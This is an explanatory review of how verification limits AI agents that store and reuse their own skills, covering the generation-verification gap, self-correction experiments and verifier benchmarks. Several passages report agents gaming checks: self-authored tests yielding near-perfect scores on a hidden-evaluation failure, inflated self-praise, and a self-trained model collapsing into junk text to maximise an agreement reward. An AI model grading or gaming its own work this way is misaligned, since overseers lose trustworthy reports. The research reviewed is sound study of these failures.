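# The generation-verification gap as a limit on agents that extend their own capabilities

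## Agents that build their own skills, and why checking might limit them

An AI agent is a large language model run in a loop with tools. The model selects an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, receives the result, and selects another, until it marks the job as finished. Since about 2023, researchers have built agents that also save procedures from one job and reuse them in the next. These agents can improve without any change to the model. In *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, Wang (2026) gives everyday examples of an agent learning to find useful information, choose the right tool, or check that a task is complete.

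A model can easily write many new procedures, but some will be wrong, so someone or something has to check them before the agent relies on them. Many researchers suspect that this checking sets the limit on how far an agent can extend its own capabilities. They discuss this in terms of the "generation-verification gap", which is roughly how much a model's output improves when a checker filters it.

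### Agents, harnesses and skills

An agent's harness is the software around the model. According to Modular's *Agent harnesses*, it keeps the state of the conversation, shows the model its available tools, executes approved actions, returns the results, and determines whether to prompt the model again or stop.

A skill is a procedure stored outside the model, as code or written instructions, that the agent can reuse. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), split a skill into four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that carries out the task, a rule for when to stop, and an interface through which the agent or another skill can call it. In a function that reads the date from an invoice, the condition is that the input is an invoice, the policy is the code, the stopping rule is to end once it has found a date or failed to, and the interface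 is the function's name, input and output.

A skill is often just a folder. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a format in which each folder holds a file of instructions, headed by a name and a short description, and sometimes scripts. The agent sees every name and description at the start and opens the rest only when a skill looks relevant. The description therefore largely determines when the agent will use the skill, and an exaggerated description can do as much harm as bad code.

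A skill library is the store from which the agent retrieves its skills. A skill that is callable code is also a tool, although Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, uses "tool" only for functions that someone else supplies and maintains. Li's survey covers 124 papers on libraries that change with use, up to the end of May 2026. Two of these papers date from 2023 and 103 from 2026.

Self-extension means that an agent adds to its own skills, tools or harness without any new training of the model, and reuses the additions. Developers can already build this from published parts. In *Developer's Guide to Building ADK Agents with Skills*, Nigam and Saboo (2026) show users of Google's agent software how to set up a "skill factory" that lets an agent write new skills on demand. Anthropic's article ends with the hope that agents will one day create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Evaluation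 is already hard for people. According to Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, most skill authors had no means of telling whether an edit had improved a skill.

### One skill on its way through the loop

Li divides the life of a skill into eight stages, but the argument depends mainly on four: the agent proposes a skill, something checks it, the harness stores it, and the agent retrieves it later.

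In a hypothetical example, a company gives its agent forty invoices from American suppliers and asks for a list in date order. The agent writes a function that finds the first string of the form 03/04/2026 and reads it as month, day, year. It runs the function on all the invoices and gets a sensible date for each. The harness saves the function under the description "reads the date from an invoice". A month later, somebody asks the same agent to flag late payments. The agent finds the description and calls the function without writing any new code.

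Then the company takes on British suppliers, who put the day first. An invoice of 3 April carries the string 03/04/2026, and the function returns 4 March without an error. Invoices dated the 13th of the month or later do cause an error, since there is no thirteenth month, and the agent will notice those. Of the 365 dates in a year, 221 cause an error, 12 come out right because the day and month are the same number (5 May is 05/05 in both formats), and 132 come out wrong without an error.

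If the agent misread a date in a single answer, the company would pay for the mistake once, but a stored function can repeat the mistake whenever the agent reuses it. If each mistake costs *c* and the fault affects a share *f* of *n* calls, the total cost is *n* × *f* × *c*. With fifty British invoices a month, spread evenly over the year, the function would get about eighteen dates wrong every month. Any later skill that calls the function, such as one that works out late fees, inherits its errors. The savings from a good skill multiply in the same way, which is the reason to store skills.

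*When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) compared the reuse of skills before and after a change in the environment, in four task settings with two models. After the change, skills that had previously helped could lower task performance by more than 10 percentage points, or raise the cost of a run by nearly 40%, compared with having no skill. In milder cases, task success held steady and only the savings shrank. Soatto proposes replaying checks from earlier successful runs and repairing whatever now fails. Checking a skill only when it is stored may not be enough, since the date function worked correctly at that point.

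### Who or what does the checking

A verifier is whatever decides whether a candidate is good. It may be the model's own judgement, a set of tests the agent writes, or a check from outside the agent.

The model's own judgement takes almost no extra effort to get and works on anything the model can read, including written advice that no program can run, but it tends to be lenient. An engineer at Anthropic, writing about harnesses for long coding jobs, found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a human could see that it was mediocre. Having a separate agent judge the work did not remove the leniency, but made it easier to correct by changing the instructions. In the invoice case, a model that assumed American dates when writing the function may well assume them again when reviewing it.

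Tests are a firmer check because the code has to run. The agent can make up ten invoices, write down the date it expects from each, and compare these with the function's output, which will reveal a crash or a missing date. But the expected answers come from the same model that wrote the function. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, call this a structural conflict of interest, since the agent can change both what is being tested and the test itself. In their experiments, agents gave themselves near-perfect scores while doing poorly on an evaluation hidden from them.

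Outside checks rely on something the agent does not control, such as an environment in which an action works or fails, a scoring program, a proof checker, or a person. For the invoices, it could be the accounts department. One research system, SkillOpt, accepts a change to a skill only if the agent then does better on tasks set aside for this check, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's SkillOpt boosts GPT-5.5 by using nothing but a trained Markdown file*. An outside check can still be too narrow. Even an accountant who made no mistakes would have passed the date function after checking it only on the forty American invoices.

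Chen (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, had models repeatedly rewrite skills written by human experts, with no task, run or judgement to guide them. Agents did worse with the rewritten skills for every model and on every benchmark. After thirty rounds, they had lost an average of 15 points on SkillsBench, a benchmark for agent skills. The rewriting made each skill more like what the model would have written from the topic alone, and knowledge that the model did not have was lost first. This is evidence about how good skills decay, not about how many new skills an unchecked agent would get right.

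### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes a bad candidate and a false rejection when it turns away a good one. The admission gate is the check that a new skill must pass before the agent may use it. A gate that rejects every skill never makes a false acceptance, but it is useless because it also keeps out every good skill.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent proposes 100 skills, 60 of them good, and that the gate wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones and wrongly accepts 25% of the bad ones. The library then receives 54 good skills and 10 bad ones, so about 16% of it is bad. If the agent proposes 1,000 skills of the same quality, the library is ten times larger but still 16% bad. Halving the false acceptance rate lowers that share to about 8%. Better proposals also lower it, to about 6% if 80 of the 100 are good and the gate is unchanged.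 Anyone who argues that only checking matters must therefore explain why the model's proposals won't improve.

How low the two errors can go depends on the evidence. Guo and colleagues give a bound for any gate that sees only what the agent sees. Write α for the probability of a false rejection and β for that of a false acceptance. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

Here P₊ is the distribution of the visible evidence when the candidate does no harm, and P₋ is the distribution when it makes things worse. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ give to the same observable event. It is 1 when the evidence separates the two cases perfectly and 0 when it looks the same in both. The forty American invoices give identical results for a function that can also read British dates and for one that cannot. TV is therefore 0 for these two functions,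 the error rates sum to at least 1, and the gate can do no better than a coin toss at telling them apart. One British invoice from late in the month, with its correct date known, would distinguish the two functions.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete for every possible program. A sound gate never approves a change that fails to improve the agent, and a complete gate never blocks one that does. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Few skills resemble that candidate, and a date reader does not. If testing has a fixed limit and the list of candidates is finite, a gate can be both sound and complete, but only for the score that the limited test measures. Moser and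 colleagues also construct a series of changes in which that score rises at every step while real performance falls.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that checking limits self-extension can mean quite different things.

The weak form of the claim is that agents extend their capabilities fastest where checking is easy, an idea related to what some AI researchers call the "verifier's law". Agents would then improve at code and formal proofs sooner than at business advice, though they could still improve slowly at advice. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a similar view. Sutton says discovery requires variation, evaluation and retention of what works, and that ordinary generative models lack the evaluation. The article does not settle how far systems with an added evaluator can go outside games, programming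 and other clearly testable work.

The middle form holds that an agent can *reliably* keep only what it can check. Unchecked additions may work, but the agent has no grounds for relying on them. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) argued that a machine can build and maintain a body of knowledge only to the extent that it can "verify that knowledge itself". His example was the chess computer Deep Blue, which could verify a move by searching ahead but had to take its formula for scoring positions from human experts. Sutton's principle is stricter than the middle form, which lets an accountant count as a verifier. He wanted the machine to do its own checking because a system that needs people to find its errors can grow only as large as people can monitor. The claim has since become common in applied work. *SureRoute* (2026), on software that plans chemical syntheses, says that the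 bottleneck for self-improving scientific AI has moved from generation to verification. Such statements are evidence of what researchers in the field believe, but they don't test whether the claim is true.

The strong form of the claim is that an agent's gains cannot exceed its ability to check. Whether this is plausible depends on what "gains" means. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) distinguishes finding acceptable solutions more often from widening the set of tasks for which the verifier could accept any solution. Lu's experiment used a simple search program, with no language model, to repair small logic programs. When the search learned from each failed check, the average number of checks per repair fell from 1,094 to about 10, but the set of 2,187 solvable tasks stayed the same. An agent can therefore get much better at its work with an unchanged verifier,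 and the ceiling, if there is one, is on the set of tasks with solutions the verifier could accept.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) derives a different ceiling, caused by measurement error. Its rule accepts a change only if the gains on tasks the agent used to fail are large enough to offset both possible losses on tasks it used to pass and the error of the evaluation. Suppose the invoice agent already reads 98 dates in 100 correctly, and the evaluation can be off by three points. No change can gain more than two points, so none can pass. The agent might still write a better function that would benefit anyone who installed it, but the rule could not confirm the improvement. The paper also shows that this ceiling depends on the rule. Measuring each change's actual losses on the old tasks, instead of assuming the worst case, may make it possible to confirm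 improvements that the cruder rule rejects.

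## The generation-verification gap, defined and measured

A language model can write many answers, keep those it judges to be good, and train on them. It often improves, even though nobody has given it new information. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines when this works, and a lot of later research builds on its definition of the generation-verification gap.

### The definition

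The definition uses a generator *f*, which writes answers, and a verifier *g*, which scores them. The same model can serve as both. J(*f*) is the average true value *u* of the generator's answers on a task, measured by having *f* answer each prompt many times. For a mathematics problem, *u* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Nobody knows *u* while the filtering takes place, so the verifier supplies its own score, u_g, as a substitute. A weight function *w* then turns this score into a weight. The simplest one is a pass mark, which gives an answer a weight of 1 if its score is high enough and 0 if it is not. Multiplying the generator's probability of each answer by the answer's weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to 1, produces f[w(u_g)], the generator's output after filtering. The gap is the difference in true score:

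gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

If 50% of a model's answers are correct, and 58% of the answers that pass its own check are correct, the gap is 8 percentage points. The gap is negative if the check passes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

A model that is right 99% of the time cannot have a gap of more than one percentage point, however good the verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. For each prompt, they divide the gain from filtering by the difference between the highest possible score and the generator's unfiltered score, and they average the results over prompts.

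In a round of self-improvement, the model trains on the filtered answers and becomes a new model, *f′*. If ε is the most by which the new model's score can differ from that of the filtered answers, then

J(f′) − J(f) ≥ gap(f, g) − ε

The inequality sets a minimum for the improvement, and the same assumption sets a maximum of gap + ε. When training copies the filtered answers closely, a round therefore improves the model by about as much as filtering improved its answers.

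### Why hard tasks need stricter verifiers

Suppose that a share *p* of the candidates for one prompt is good. The verifier passes good candidates at a rate *t* and bad ones at a rate β, the false acceptance rate. The good share of what it keeps is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)β)

The gap for this prompt is that share minus *p*. It is positive whenever *t* is larger than β and the candidates include both good and bad ones. The table shows the results for a verifier that passes 90% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones, and how low β would have to be for 90% of the kept candidates to be good.

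| Good before filtering | Good after filtering | Gap | β needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 27 points | 6.7% |
| 20% | 43% | 23 points | 2.5% |
| 5% | 14% | 9 points | 0.5% |
| 1% | 3% | 2 points | 0.1% |

Filtering multiplies the odds of good to bad by t/β, which is 3 for this verifier. At *p* = 40%, the odds rise from 2:3 to 2:1. At *p* = 5%, they rise from 1:19 to only 3:19. Raising the odds from 1:19 to 9:1, or 90% good, takes a factor of 171, which requires a β of about 0.005.

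The gap is positive in every row, even the last, where 97% of the candidates that pass are bad. A positive gap therefore doesn't show that an agent can rely on what it keeps. The relevant measure for a skill library is the share of accepted skills that are good.

Very low false acceptance rates are also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that β is below 0.5%, a developer would have to see the verifier reject about 600 bad candidates in a row.

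Combining checks can help. If five checks each had the rates in the example and made their errors independently, requiring a candidate to pass all five would multiply the odds by 243, but would also reject about 41% of the good candidates. Real checks share some of their errors. Song and colleagues asked Qwen-2 72B to check its own answers to school mathematics problems in three different ways. Each check alone gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points. Requiring all three gave 3.65 points, more than any single check but well below the sum of the three.

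The rates also vary with which model wrote the solution. On *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking individual steps in solutions to advanced mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. Both models were worst at catching wrong steps in solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two strongest verifiers in the comparison. That fits earlier evidence that the errors of weaker generators are easier to catch. An agent moving to harder work may therefore face both a lower *p* and a higher β.

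### What carries over to stored skills

Song and colleagues studied model training, but the definition of the gap and the arithmetic above apply directly to an agent that stores skills, because it also generates candidates and filters them.

The bound on improvement does not apply to stored skills. It compares the model before and after training on the same kind of prompt, but a skill is useful only if the harness retrieves it for a later task and it works there. The invoice function, for example, did not work on British invoices. Storage does avoid one source of error, because the harness saves an accepted function exactly as the agent wrote it, while training copies accepted answers into the model's parameters imperfectly. But a bad skill can affect every task in which the agent calls it, whereas one wrong answer among the thousands used in training usually has little influence.

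*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) covers a case closer to stored skills, with no retraining. A model proposes rewrites, and the loop keeps the one that scores best on a small set of questions, which it reuses across rounds. The measured gains overstated the gains on 600 held-out questions per task, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose an agent tests four rewrites of a skill on 32 tasks each, and each rewrite has a true success rate of 70%. If luck affects each score independently, the best score will average about 78%, even though the rewrites are equally good. With 256 tasks each, it will average about 73%. A gate can therefore record gains round after round when the skill has not improved.

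### What Song and colleagues measured

Song and colleagues tested models released up to 2024, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but few later studies cover as many models and tasks. They used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They sampled 128 answers for each prompt, and the model checked each answer once. Depending on the run, it gave the probability that the answer was correct, wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict or a score out of ten, or compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

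Song and colleagues tested 21 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When a model reasoned first and then marked each answer right or wrong, the gap ranged from roughly zero to 4.1 points. The relative gap tended to grow with training computation. When models instead scored answers out of ten, it rose from 1.6% for the smallest Qwen-2 model to 10.0%, 13.7% and 14.3% for successively larger ones. The researchers conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of training computation. The absolute gap had no such trend, and neither did the relative gap in two of the three families of assistant models. Since agents usually run on assistant models, it would be unwise to assume the trend holds for them.

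Song and colleagues also write that small models cannot improve themselves, and name Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. Their results fully support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. The other two had positive gaps under most methods of checking, though many were below one point. Kim later tested six assistant models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, in *SIEVE*. A simple self-check brought no gain on GSM8K for any of them. This may be partly because newer models make few mistakes on such problems, but the result still counts against expecting self-checking to start helping once small models improved.

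In another experiment, Song and colleagues had one model check another's answers. The gap grew when they used a larger verifier with the same generator, but shrank when they used a larger generator with the same verifier, because the larger generator's mistakes were harder to detect. When a small model checked a large one, the gap was not reliably positive.

Results varied greatly with the type of task. On 3,610 trivia questions, the Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% correctly, but checking their own answers never raised their accuracy by even one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that checking adds little because a model either has the relevant fact or does not.

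They also tried 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Sudoku is a standard example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve, at least for large grids, but no model with fewer than 70 billion parameters gained more than 0.6 points. Qwen-2 72B gained 17 points, from 9% to 26%, and Llama 3.1 70B gained 5.5, while Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B got slightly worse. Even for Qwen-2 72B, about three in four of the filtered answers were wrong, though a short program could have checked every grid without error. How easy a task is to check in principle therefore matters less than whether the verifier in use can check it.

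Repeating the process brought quickly diminishing returns. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of filtering and training, for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. On harder mathematics problems, this took about four rounds. The models' answers also became less varied. The models were more likely to be right within a few attempts, but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts.

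A further test with the 7-billion-parameter model suggests that imperfect checking caused this loss. The model kept its variety when true labels were used as the verifier, but lost it again when a larger model was used, because it settled on wrong answers that the larger model had accepted. An agent with a fixed model will not lose variety through training in this way, though the skills it stores may still lead it back to the same methods.

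### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, dispute the conclusion that facts show no gap. They distinguish three kinds of gap. A computational gap arises when a solution is easier to check than to find, as in Sudoku. An aesthetic gap arises when a model can prefer good writing that it could not produce. A factual gap resembles a person recognising a name they could not recall.

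Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a fictional cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. During training, they asked each model to state the facts and, separately, to judge true and false versions of them. The models learned to judge a fact before they could state it, and in most cases further training closed this gap. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

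On this account, a factual gap exists only for facts that a model has seen often enough to recognise but not often enough to recall. Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song's trivia questions showed no gap because the models had already learned the facts well. That can't be the whole explanation, since the models got most of the questions wrong. Many of the other facts may have been too unfamiliar for the models to state or recognise, which would also produce no gap.

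The two teams also measured different things. Davidson and colleagues compared accuracy on two kinds of question, using false statements supplied by the researchers. Song and colleagues measured the gain when a model filters its own answers, and a model's own mistakes may be harder for it to reject than statements supplied by someone else.

The size of this difference matters for current models. GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of the correct scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the false ones. Putting *p* = 0.5, *t* = 0.8 and β = 0.12 into the formula gives 87% correct after filtering, a gap of 37 points. But this assumes that GPT-5.4 rejects its own wrong scores as readily as those the researchers made up, which the researchers did not test.

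When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to a fact and trained models on the new version, the models began to state the new answer but continued to accept the old one. An agent that checks a skill against its model's stored knowledge could similarly approve a procedure written for an earlier version of a program.

### Learning from a majority vote

A model can also check its answers without judging any of them individually, by answering a question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used such votes in place of true labels. At each training step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 16 mathematics problems 32 times each and was rewarded for every answer that matched the most common one for that problem.

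At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate on held-out competition problems as at the start. With two of the three training sets, it matched the peak of a model trained on true answers. With the third and harder set, DAPO, it reached 75% of that model's final performance, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. By the end, it responded to every question with almost random text followed by the same final answer. This earned the maximum reward because the model was rewarded for agreement among its own answers.

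The hundreds of steps of progress here aren't directly comparable to the two or three rounds in Song's experiments, because one of Song's rounds included 2,000 training updates, while a step here was a single update on 16 problems. Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model on the problems of a test, still without true answers, and compared it with a simple vote by the original model. The trained model's vote was only slightly better. Much of the benefit of self-training may therefore come from making a single answer nearly as good as the original model's vote.

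Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by using a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of DAPO, to decide when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, even when they picked those problems by how often the model agreed with itself. Taking the votes once, from the original model, and never updating them delayed it too, with about the same performance and much more stable training. In that version, the model could no longer change its own verifier by changing its answers. The conflict of interest that Guo and colleagues describe could lead an agent into the same kind of failure without any retraining.

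### When the right answer is there but the model doesn't pick it

Some researchers use "generation-verification gap" to mean how much more often a model's samples include a correct answer than the model selects one. Calling this the "selection shortfall" avoids confusion with Song's gap. Song's gap is the improvement a verifier achieves, so a large one is good, whereas the selection shortfall is the improvement the verifier fails to achieve.

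*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the quantities involved. If each sample for a question is correct with probability *q*, then the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. For eight samples with a 20% chance each, that is 83%. A perfect selector's score is the average of this probability over all questions. The headroom is that score minus the average of *q*, which is the most that selection could gain. A real selector's recovery is the share of the headroom it achieves.

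Jain measured these quantities in *The Self-Verification Cliff* on 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, so grading is exact. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer in eight samples on 54.7% of the problems. When it used its own judgement to choose among the samples, it picked a correct answer on 41.9%, recovering 36% of the headroom. If Jain uses "headroom" in the sense just given, a single sample was correct about 35% of the time, since 41.9 lies 36% of the way from 34.7 to 54.7. On that reading, self-checking raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, out of a possible 20. The experiment shows a positive gap in Song's sense and a large selection shortfall, about 13 points.

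Jain also tried outside verifiers. A stronger model from another family picked correctly 3.5 percentage points more often than the generator had, and a weaker one 2.3 points less often. These differences amount to three and two of the 86 problems, so either could be due to chance, though their directions match Song's experiments with pairs of models. The shortfall itself is 11 problems, with a rough 95% interval of 7 to 21 points.

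Jain also reports that the shortfall widens as generators improve, but the comparison involves only two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, and the second recovered slightly more of its headroom, 43%. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the idea, finding that training a model to solve a kind of problem better did not make it correspondingly better at checking its solutions. If that holds generally, stronger generators will leave more correct answers unrecognised unless someone improves the checking separately.

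Larger samples also show the shortfall, though with majority votes in place of the model's own judgement. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) drew 32 answers to each of 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of questions with a correct answer among the 32 was 22.4 points higher than the share the majority vote got right (95% interval 19.0 to 26.2). For Qwen3-4B, the gap was 10.8 points (8.0 to 13.8). These figures probably exaggerate what better selection could achieve, because with four options per question, random guessing would almost always include the right answer in 32 tries. A lucky guess is much less likely on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

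On one set of trivia questions, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that 32 samples from Qwen3-14B included a correct answer for 69.5% of questions, while a majority vote selected a correct answer for 49.2%. Selecting with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, did no better, at 45.8%. On an easier set, doubling the samples from 16 to 32 raised the share of questions with a correct answer among the samples from 86.0% to 87.9%. The vote's accuracy rose by 0.3 points and the probe's did not rise, so the extra samples mainly added correct answers that neither method selected.

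Voting can even lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurt small models on most problems in a hard science set. A perfect rule for choosing the number of votes on each problem appeared to gain 14 to 17 points over a single sample, but part of that gain came from choosing and scoring on the same samples. A more realistic figure was 10 to 14 points.

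Checking is only one of the limits. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* separates three reasons for failure. The model may not have sampled enough to find a correct answer it can produce, it may have found one but not picked it, or it may have no chance of producing one. More sampling helps with the first problem and better verification with the second, but neither helps with the third.

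*When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could recognise good reasoning on problems it could not solve. The test used 51 AIME problems on which the model had failed in all of 1,024 attempts. The results met none of the criteria the researchers had set in advance. A perfect outside verifier would not help this model on such problems either, because it would have no correct answer to accept.

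## Models as judges of their own work

A model's own judgement is the easiest check for an agent to get, but early experiments with it went badly. Newer models do much better, though they still miss many mistakes.

### Four ways for a model to check itself

In the simplest check, the model labels an answer correct or incorrect. An agent can use this label directly to decide which answers to accept, but many models label almost every answer correct.

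A developer can also ask the model to score each answer and give reasons, then use the scores to rank candidates. The scores are useful only if correct answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had a model repeatedly revise its answers in response to its own checks. The scores it gave its answers rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat.

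In pairwise comparison, the model picks the better of two answers, so it doesn't need a consistent scale. But if an agent compares two bad skills this way, it will still pick a bad one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models used as judges favour answers in a certain position and answers they wrote themselves.

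In critique and revision, the model lists the faults in its answer and then rewrites it. This can fix a bad answer, but a mistaken critique can also ruin a good one. Researchers call this method "self-correction", and most of the early debate was about it.

### Being told when an answer is wrong

In 2023, several teams reported that models could correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated some of these experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again with the review in its context, for up to two rounds.

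Two of the earlier teams had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. The model could not change an answer that was already right, so its accuracy could not fall. With this rule, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. When the model itself decided whether to keep its answer, its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round and was 41.8% after two. GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K with the rule and fell to 89.0% without it.

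Guessing could account for most of GPT-3.5's gain. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that is told its answer is wrong has four left. If it guessed at random among those four, and guessed again from the remaining three if wrong, it would fix half of its errors and reach 87.9%.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions from each of these sets, so a four-point drop in accuracy is a difference of eight questions. But after two rounds of reviewing their answers, all four models they tested were less accurate than at the start on every test they took, and rewording the review request did not change this. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its answers. When it changed an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one.

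Other gains from self-correction arose because the first prompt was poor. In one writing task, self-correction raised the score from 53% to 61%. When Huang and colleagues gave the model fuller instructions at the start, it scored 82% on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75%. They also tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers. The debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

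### Puzzles and plans with an outside verifier

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses tasks that a simple program can check without error. The Game of 24 involves combining four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring involves colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Blocksworld requires a plan for stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

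GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind. In one version, it criticised its own answers for up to 15 rounds. In another, a program checked its answers and returned only whether each was right. In a third, GPT-4 received the same prompt up to 15 times, with no feedback or record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer.

| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Program's verdict as feedback | Repeated attempts, program checks |
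|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Repeated attempts did about as well without feedback as with it, so most of the gain came from trying often and having a reliable check. Blocksworld was a partial exception, as GPT-4 reached 87% when the program also pointed out the first mistake in each plan.

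When Stechly and colleagues measured GPT-4's verdicts separately, the model accepted 5 of 118 valid graph colourings (4%) and 25 of 382 invalid ones (7%). Filtering by its verdicts would therefore have made the output worse. In Blocksworld, the one task where self-critique helped, GPT-4 accepted 85% of valid plans and 19% of invalid ones.

These results bear on a common argument that checking must be easier than generating because, for many problems, it takes less computation. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes a version of this argument for long chains of logical deduction. Even a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with a fixed number of layers can check such a chain, whereas producing one is a harder class of problem. Stechly and colleagues argue that this difference in computation should be largely irrelevant if language models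 mostly retrieve material similar to their training data. The graph colouring results support their doubt, as do Song's experiments with Sudoku. The theory describes what a transformer could compute, but a particular model may not have learned to do it in training.

### Where self-correction worked

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed papers published up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Models could usually improve an answer once they had reliable feedback, so the difficulty was in producing the critique.

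Self-correction worked when an answer could be split into parts that were easier to check. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. An agent could likewise check a long skill one function at a time, though it might miss faults in how the functions work together.

Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, and after training on many example critiques, often more than 100,000. Kamoi and colleagues warn that some studies with outside feedback overstated the benefit. In these studies, the model could search the web when reviewing its answer but not when first writing it, so the gain may have come from the search.

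### What reasoning models changed

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write out long reasoning before they answer. These "reasoning models" are much better at finding mistakes. *Hard2Verify*, from October 2025, tested how well 29 verifiers find mistakes in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the solutions' 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. They marked 58% of the steps correct. The table gives the results for six of the verifiers.

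| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| o3 | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, the only two in the table that are not reasoning models, accepted nearly everything. The six models differ in many other ways, so varying how long one model reasons is a better test. When gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, went from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting, a score combining its two rates rose from 61 to 75. But taking majority votes over as many as 16 short checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

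The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. GPT-5 accepted 36 of these and 10 of the 158 flawed ones, so filtering raised the share of correct solutions from 21% to 78%. GPT-4.1 accepted 41 correct and 126 flawed solutions, which raised the share only to 25%. GPT-5 was worse at locating errors than at judging whole solutions, and correctly identified the first wrong step in 63% of the flawed ones. An agent has to locate the fault to repair a skill, though an admission gate uses only the verdict.

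The results do not show that models are always especially bad at catching their own errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble with Gemini's wrong steps, which may simply have been harder to spot. GPT-5 was better at catching its own mistakes than Gemini's, and all three models found Claude Sonnet 4's the easiest to catch.

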